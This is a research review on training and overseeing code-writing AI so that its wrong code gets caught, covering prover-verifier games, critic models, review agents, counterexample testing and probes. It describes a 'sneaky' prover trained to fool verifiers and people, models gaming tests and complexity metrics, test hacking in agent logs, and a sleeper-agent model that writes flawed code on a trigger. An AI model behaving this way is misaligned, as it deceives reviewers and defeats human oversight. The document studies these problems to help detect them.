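Developers have been slow to reward code with language-model judges, and according to *Aletheia* (2026), test execution is still the dominant signal. Where developers do use a judge, it may not score readability. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software agents with a rubric-based judge, and half of the rubric's weight is on whether the agent's steps made progress and followed a sensible strategy. An agent could do well on both and still submit a patch that is hard to read.

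In Fetanat's replay study, 67% of a judge-trained model's answers were invalid Python, compared with 63% for the version trained on tests. Nearly all the failures were mismatched brackets. The study shows how little a judge may react to obvious damage. It does not show that the judge's reward caused the damage, because the two versions failed at similar rates and the records needed to find the cause are missing.

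The judge approved at least one of 32 answers on 96.7% of the problems before the damage and on 94.0% afterwards. With 128 answers per problem, the figure was 96.4%, or 66.5% excluding approvals of invalid code. At least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3% of problems, but that figure is too low because many prompts did not give the function name that the tests used.

These scores understate how well the judge would work as a reward, because one approval among many attempts is enough to count, whereas training rewards each answer separately. On single answers, the judge scored the judge-trained model 16 points below the untrained one, while the tests scored it 22 points below. A judge like this would push a model towards valid code, but only weakly, and adding a syntax check to the reward would take almost no extra computation.

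Model judges vary widely in how closely their readability ratings match people's. On a benchmark that Kadam cites, judges' ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with a written rubric and a correction for length, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's ratings of the code it scored. A current model may therefore be good enough to measure readability. Using it as a reward is riskier, since training would reinforce whatever the judge overrates. In another study that Kadam cites, every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments.

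### Rewards from a weaker checker

Another approach rewards a strong model for solutions that a much weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes this as a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trusted verifier. It proves that the game goes wrong if the prover moves first. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, let the verifier lead and tried the idea at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics, with models from the GPT-4 family. Their training works in rounds:

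1. The researchers split a set of problems with known answers in two, one half for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
3. They train the prover with PPO in two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones that do.
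4. They start the next round with fresh copies of both models and add the latest prover's solutions to the verifier's examples, so that the new verifier learns to catch the tricks that fooled the last one.

The prover's reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

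The helpful prover therefore loses a lot of reward for a very convincing mistake, whereas the simple-test reward gave full reward to wrong programs that passed. But the penalty does not always increase with convincingness. A wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average loses 0.2, while an unconvincing one loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training worked better that way.

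For comparison, they also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong. With the prover–verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were correct more often than the initial model's, but only about as easy to judge.

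The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge over the rounds. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the human study had design flaws, but if the result is right, the training also produces a model that is good at fooling reviewers.

Training for legibility with the prover-verifier game lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the game, against 80% for training on correctness alone. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both the instability and the poor legibility.

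Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solutions so that the verifier can check them, while keeping the same answers. With much smaller models, this method scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%. They point out that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. They did not test legibility on people.

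Nobody seems to have repeated Kirchner's experiment using code. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a verifier questions an expert about a Python program that has a 50% chance of containing a subtle bug, and the expert argues for accepting the program whether or not it has the bug. This tests whether questioning helps a checker, but it doesn't involve training a model to write programs that are easier to check.

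The main obstacle to using the prover-verifier game for code is reliably labeling solutions as correct. In grade-school mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. For code, the label would come from tests. If the tests accept a partial solution, the verifier learns to rate it as correct, and the helpful prover gets more reward by making it convincing. The game therefore needs strong tests even more than ordinary training does.

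A translator for code looks more promising, because it only has to preserve behaviour. Developers could run the original and rewritten programs on thousands of random inputs and compare their outputs without knowing the correct ones. Any bug in the original would survive the rewriting, but a reviewer might find it more easily.

Formal verification is the strictest way to check code. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward comes from a tool that tries to prove that a program meets a written specification. A reviewer who trusts the tool could read the specification instead of the code. But if the specification for a leap-year function requires only that the year be divisible by 4, the tool will accept a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Perhaps for this reason, the method also audits the submitted program, and the audit can override the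 proof.

### Feedback while the agent works

Developers can also steer a model without training it. Chapados and colleagues measured an agent's code after every turn that changed it and put a short report in front of the agent before its next turn. They compared five versions:

- no messages;
- a reminder with the same instructions as the reports but no measurements;
- a complexity report, which lists every function just changed with a cyclomatic complexity above 6;
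- a coverage report, which lists changed lines that the agent's own tests never run;
- both reports.

Four models worked on three benchmarks. In Commit0 they rebuilt Python libraries from specifications, in SlopCodeBench they kept extending their own programs, and in SWE-EVO they updated existing projects to the next release. The table compares the reports against the reminder, so it doesn't show the effect of the reminder alone. Correctness is the share of hidden tests passed, shown with 95% intervals.

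| Benchmark and model | Erosion with the reminder | Change in erosion from complexity reports | Change in correctness from both reports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | −0.12 | +4.4 (−1.2 to 10.0) |
| Commit0: GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.23 | −0.12 | +4.7 (−1.6 to 11.0) |
| Commit0: Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −2.3 (−10.2 to 5.6) |
| Commit0: GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | −0.27 | +3.3 (−4.8 to 11.5) |
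| SlopCodeBench: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.43 | −0.43 | −2.4 (−6.1 to 1.2) |
| SlopCodeBench: GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.0 (−3.1 to 3.2) |
| SlopCodeBench: Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −5.8 (−15.9 to 4.3) |
| SlopCodeBench: GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −0.69 | −2.8 (−6.3 to 0.8) |

Erosion almost disappeared on SlopCodeBench. On SWE-EVO it fell by only about 0.004, from an average of 0.33, because most of the code there already existed.

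Erosion is not an independent check on these reports. It counts functions with a complexity above 10, so an agent that keeps every function within the reports' limit of 6 gets an erosion of 0, which it can do just by splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into their callers, only 3% to 46% of the improvement remained on Commit0 and 8% to 18% on SlopCodeBench.

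The total number of branches helps show whether the agents simplified their code or only split it up. On Commit0 it changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM, so those models mostly rearranged their logic. On SlopCodeBench it fell by 14% to 21% for every model except Haiku, and verbosity improved for the same three models, so those agents removed some logic and repetition as well as splitting functions. Splitting may also help reviewers. In the APPS study, evaluators found a bug easily because it was in a small, named helper function. But Chapados and colleagues didn't have people read the code, so nobody knows whether the agents split it in sensible places.

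No single model had a detectable change in correctness on any benchmark, though many of the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of several points. In a joint analysis of the four models on SlopCodeBench, the odds of passing a test with both reports were 0.82 times the odds with the reminder (95% interval 0.70 to 0.96). If 90% of tests passed with the reminder, about 88% would pass with both reports. The pooled estimate, a loss of 1.7 points, was not statistically significant, but it became significant when the researchers counted unfinished runs as failures. A small loss of correctness therefore seems more likely than not on that benchmark. On the other two, the pooled estimates were slightly positive.

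The reminder alone takes even less effort and gives some of the benefit. On SlopCodeBench, it lowered Haiku's erosion by 0.383, and adding complexity reports lowered it by only another 0.045. Coverage reports alone raised average erosion on the benchmark by 0.057, so feedback on one goal can worsen results on another.

### The comparison with taking several samples

A method that calls a model several times should be compared with more than a single attempt, because a developer could use the same number of calls to make several attempts and keep the best. Kadam's re-evaluation therefore uses best-of-*n* sampling as its baseline. This draws *n* programs, drops those that fail the tests shown in the problem, and picks the one with the fewest and least serious analyser warnings.

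The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, with four calls per problem in every row except the first. In the analyser loop, the model gets up to three warnings at a time and revises its code. The model in the last row was trained with GRPO to pass tests without triggering warnings, and it also uses best-of-four sampling.

| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) |
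|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code, best of four | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Trained on tests and warnings, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

The analyser loop removed the most warnings, but the judge preferred the code from best-of-four sampling, as it did for all four models in the main comparison. Training removed a third of the warnings that best-of-four sampling left. The differences from best-of-four in the other two columns are too small to distinguish from chance. Two human raters also saw no clear difference. Across models, they scored the trained versions 0.07 points above best-of-four on a five-point scale and the analyser loop 0.14 points below it, with a margin of about 0.26 either way.

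This is consistent with the strong human preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found, because they compared single answers from small models, whereas Kadam's baseline had already used the same analysers to pick the best of four. Training on warnings may have largely the same effect as sampling and filtering, but it has the practical advantage that the model needs no extra calls after training.

Without any sampling, a single instruction to write good code raised warnings per 1,000 lines by 4 to 7 on all four models, compared with no instruction.

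Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-*n* on Gemma 4 31B, using the main score for what each technique was meant to improve (readability, speed or security). One technique beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse, and the other 43 were within the margin. The winner was CodeChain, a self-revision method aimed at readability, though one would expect about two such wins by chance in 66 comparisons. But 51 of the techniques beat a single attempt on every target score.

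The figure of 1 in 66 slightly understates how well the techniques that use fewer calls perform. The baseline averaged 4.2 calls per problem, while most of the trained models used one. When Kadam matched the number of calls more closely and ignored the margins of error, 19 techniques beat the baseline instead of 16.

Best-of-*n* can also favor misleading code, because it selects programs for passing a few visible tests, much as the simple-test reward did. With more samples, it has more chances to find a tidy program that passes those tests but is wrong. On an older benchmark, both Gemma models lost correctness on hidden tests as the number of samples grew. A developer who uses this method to get cleaner code should therefore filter with strong tests.

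### Gains on measures that the method did not optimise

Best-of-four sampling has the best-supported gain in readability. It picks programs by their test results and warnings, but it also raised the judge's score by 0.3 to 0.7 points over a single attempt on all four models. A blind human comparison supported the quality reward of Robeyns and Aitchison, but only for one small model. Complexity reports led to fewer branches and less repetition on SlopCodeBench, but not clearly on Commit0. The very large falls in warnings and erosion mostly do not carry over to other measures. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed an analyser's checks.

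Only the prover–verifier game has made people more accurate at judging a model's work, and only in mathematics. The code studies asked people which program they preferred or how readable a program was. Scalabrino and colleagues found that people often believe they understand code when they do not, so code that people rate more highly could even make reviewers less careful. A developer who wants code that is easier to check could compare methods by planting bugs in the output of each and counting how many the reviewers find.

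## What helps a reviewer catch wrong code that passes its tests?

The most promising way to expose code that works only on easy inputs is to run it on many inputs the reviewer did not choose. Written critiques, automated review and splitting a program into parts can also help people find or repair bugs, but researchers have tested these aids almost entirely on ordinary bugs. Wen and colleagues made this criticism in 2024 of most work on assisting human evaluators, and it still applies to the newer studies of automated review. Wen's team tested only one aid on the misleading programs from their own APPS experiment, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and it mostly failed.

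### Critiques written by a model

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a program and comments on its problems. To get programs with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then rated several critiques of the program. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

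CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time on natural bugs, which an earlier rater had already noticed. They preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, so results on inserted bugs probably overstate the critic's advantage somewhat.

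The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and edited them wrote critiques that were about as thorough as the critic's own and had fewer false alarms, though still more than when contractors worked alone.

These results measure the quality of critiques, but a reviewer has to decide whether the code is correct. In a smaller experiment with competition problems, contractors saw one correct and one wrong program and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, without running either. Critiques did not help significantly. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to sample many programs to get correct ones, and the critic could not find the bugs in the wrong ones. The programs did not come from a model trained to pass easy tests, so they are only a rough substitute for the misleading programs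 in the APPS study. The critic was also an early version, and current models would probably do much better.

### Automated review of whole changes

Current review agents can search the rest of the codebase as well as read the change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested such agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. A reviewer had found the bug before the merge in half of the changes, and people found it only afterwards in the rest. The agents were not told that there was a bug.

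| Model | Bugs found by the first comment | Bugs found by the first five comments | First five comments, only bugs discovered after merging | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 49% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 47% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 64% | 6.3 |

The bugs discovered after merging matter most here, because the original reviewers had missed them. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of these bugs. But its advantage over Opus 4.6 is 24 percentage points with five comments and 6 points with one. Much of the improvement therefore comes from writing more comments. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

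They estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure adds the half that people had caught to the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught, so it holds only if reviewers recognise every correct comment and still find everything they would have found alone. They also cite a controlled study in which expert developers actually received model-written reviews. The developers found more low-severity problems, but they did not find more high-severity ones or save time.

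Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two proprietary codebases. In some failures, the agent trusted a misleading description or code comment. Even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps, so code that looks careful may mislead an agent much as it can mislead a person.

Other benchmarks give some idea of how common false alarms are. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared agents' comments with a list of 1,505 known ones. Some versions of Claude Code matched 23–29% of the list, but only 7–8% of their comments were matches, so a reviewer would have to read about 13 comments to find each match. For the paper's own system, 25–38% of comments were matches, but they covered only 12–20% of the list. Valid comments missing from the list count as false alarms, so the true false-alarm rates are probably lower.

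A review tool can also write useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The other systems used older models such as GPT-5.2, and the best of them found about a third.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a missed bug costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's review agent, which aims to make comments with a high value of

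$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{wrong}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would take up two hours, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above 12%. If the bug would take up only 20 minutes, the chance must be above 50%. A team worried about subtle errors in important code should therefore accept more false alarms than the makers of a general tool would.

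OpenAI accepted that its review agent would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the agent's comments, compared with 46% when OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written the entire change. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own reviewer, but they say there is no clean way to measure this.

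Automated review has not clearly relieved reviewers either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet none of four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Checking AI comments also takes time, and 89% of those who answered a question about the comments said they checked whether they were valid. The survey did not measure whether reviewers caught more bugs.

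### Counterexamples and harder tests

A model's complaint about a program is much easier to check if it includes an input on which the program fails. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) accept such a counterexample only if the program and a trusted reference solution behave differently on it. In one case, a program meant to return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression multiplies the step by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 with a step of 2, the reference returns 9 and the program returns 7. If the reference is right, this check rejects every counterexample proposed against a correct program, so it removes false alarms.

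No single input can confirm a verdict of "correct", however, and a badly chosen reward can teach a model reviewer to give that verdict without looking for bugs. If "correct" always earns *b*, a valid counterexample earns *r*, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*, then looking for the bug in a buggy program earns more on average only if *pr* > *b*. In experiments with small models, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model nearly always answering "correct" without looking. But when *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

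A reviewer can use the same comparison without a model. It takes a generator of inputs and a second solution that may be very slow, as long as it is simple enough to trust. For the APPS problem about rearranging an array of 1s and −1s so that a given stretch sums to zero, a slow solution can try every rearrangement:

```python
from itertools import permutations

def slow(array, left, right):
    return int(any(sum(p[left-1:right]) == 0
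                   for p in permutations(array)))
```

There are only 222 possible queries about arrays of up to four elements. The trained model's program always prints 0 when a query reaches the end of the array, which is wrong for 28 of the 222. Ten queries picked at random would expose the bug about three times in four, and running all 222 takes a fraction of a second.

This works against programs fitted to easy inputs because a person's habits no longer determine which inputs get tested. Three of the benchmark's tests picked at random would let the program in this example through only about 2% of the time. The slow solution also supplies the expected answers, so the reviewer can run thousands of tests without working out each answer by hand. If a program fails on a share *f* of the generated inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss the bug is

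$$(1-f)^n$$

If a leap-year function checks only divisibility by 4, testing it on a thousand random years instead of a hundred cuts the chance of missing the bug from 47% to 0.05%.

Random inputs are less useful without a reference, because they then mainly reveal crashes, and training on simple tests makes crashes rarer. A language model can write complete tests instead, but these often reject correct code, as they did in Rajan's audit. It is safer to have the model generate only the inputs and to get the expected outputs from a trusted program.

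The choice of inputs still matters. A slow reference solution can't check large inputs, so it would miss a program that solves small cases by brute force and returns a fixed value for the rest. Comparing several independently written fast programs on large inputs would help, since at least one must be wrong if they disagree on a problem with a single right answer. Random numbers from a huge range are rarely equal, so the input generator should often use a small range to expose bugs that involve repeated values. A large codebase may have no simple reference. A reviewer can then compare the old and new versions on inputs that the change should not affect, though this only reveals unintended side effects.

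Nobody appears to have given evaluators such a tool and measured whether they approve fewer misleading programs.

### Splitting a program into parts

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can repair a program more easily after a model has split it into functions that each do one job. They chose 30 competition problems on which the model's program was wrong and recruited 30 programmers, 11 of them experts. GPT-4 split each program, revised the split using examples of what had helped people before, and chose among the results. The researchers compared outputs on test cases to check that splitting a program did not change its behaviour.

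Non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the split programs, compared with 30.0% of the originals. Experts repaired 90.0%, compared with 56.7%. With the split programs, non-experts reached an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. The benefit was small on easy problems. One split program handled two special cases in functions named `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, and people quickly noticed that a third special case was missing.

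How a program is split matters a lot. Moving every condition and loop into its own function helped less. When people were asked which of two splits would be more useful for repairs, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing by cyclomatic complexity was right 48.4% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples from actual repairs. So reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which split will help them.

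All the programs were wrong and the participants had to fix them, so the experiment did not test whether splitting a program stops people from approving a wrong one. The researchers say they also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Splitting programs seems promising for the APPS-trained model's code, which had few helper functions. But a reassuring function name could mislead a reviewer, for instance if `check_change` checks only some of the change a clerk must give.

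### Detecting test hacking from an agent's log

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models find test hacking and similar shortcuts in logs of coding sessions. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 logs, 249 of them without a hack, and covers 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the logs, and three software engineers checked them.

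The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one log at a time and 63% in the contrastive setting, where it could compare several logs. These are macro F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one score for hacked logs and another for clean logs, then average the two. The paper at one point wrongly describes them as the share of hacks caught. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50%. When judging single logs, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed many hacks.

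Models detected changes to tests fairly well but were much worse at detecting hacks that required understanding the context. They often marked a log as free of hacking because the user in it had accepted the work or the agent had openly described its shortcut. They also tended to label crude, incomplete solutions as poor engineering rather than hacking. That label may be right for a partial solution, but the reviewer still needs to know that the code is wrong.

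The contrastive method suits training with GRPO, which already produces several attempts at each task. A reviewer usually has only one patch, but could ask the agent for several and check where they behave differently. The hacks in TRACE were written on request, so it does not show how well detection would work on a model trained to evade the detector.

### Looking for signs inside the model

A probe is a detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Earlier researchers built one for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded the model's activations for two short exchanges in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored each program by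 how far the model's activations for it pointed in that direction.

This probe detected the sleeper agent's bad programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad program than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. Their version worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the APPS-trained model even the best setting did little better than guessing.

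One possible reason is that the probe detected a distinct internal state caused by the sleeper agent's trigger, rather than wrong code itself. The APPS-trained model has no trigger and may write correct and wrong programs in much the same way. If its wrong programs are ordinary mistakes, they involve no intent to deceive that a probe could detect.

The model may also not know which of its programs are wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on a logic task until it usually gave the answer that earned more reward, even when that answer was false. A probe fitted before this training could still detect the true answer from the model's activations. But that model had started out good at the task, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to tell whether its solution to a hard programming problem works.

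The probe's training examples may also have been unsuitable, since a question about being a helpful AI has little to do with whether a program is correct. Researchers could train a new probe on the APPS-trained model's own programs, labelled as correct or wrong, and test it on new problems. If the new probe worked, reviewers could use its score to decide which programs to test most thoroughly.
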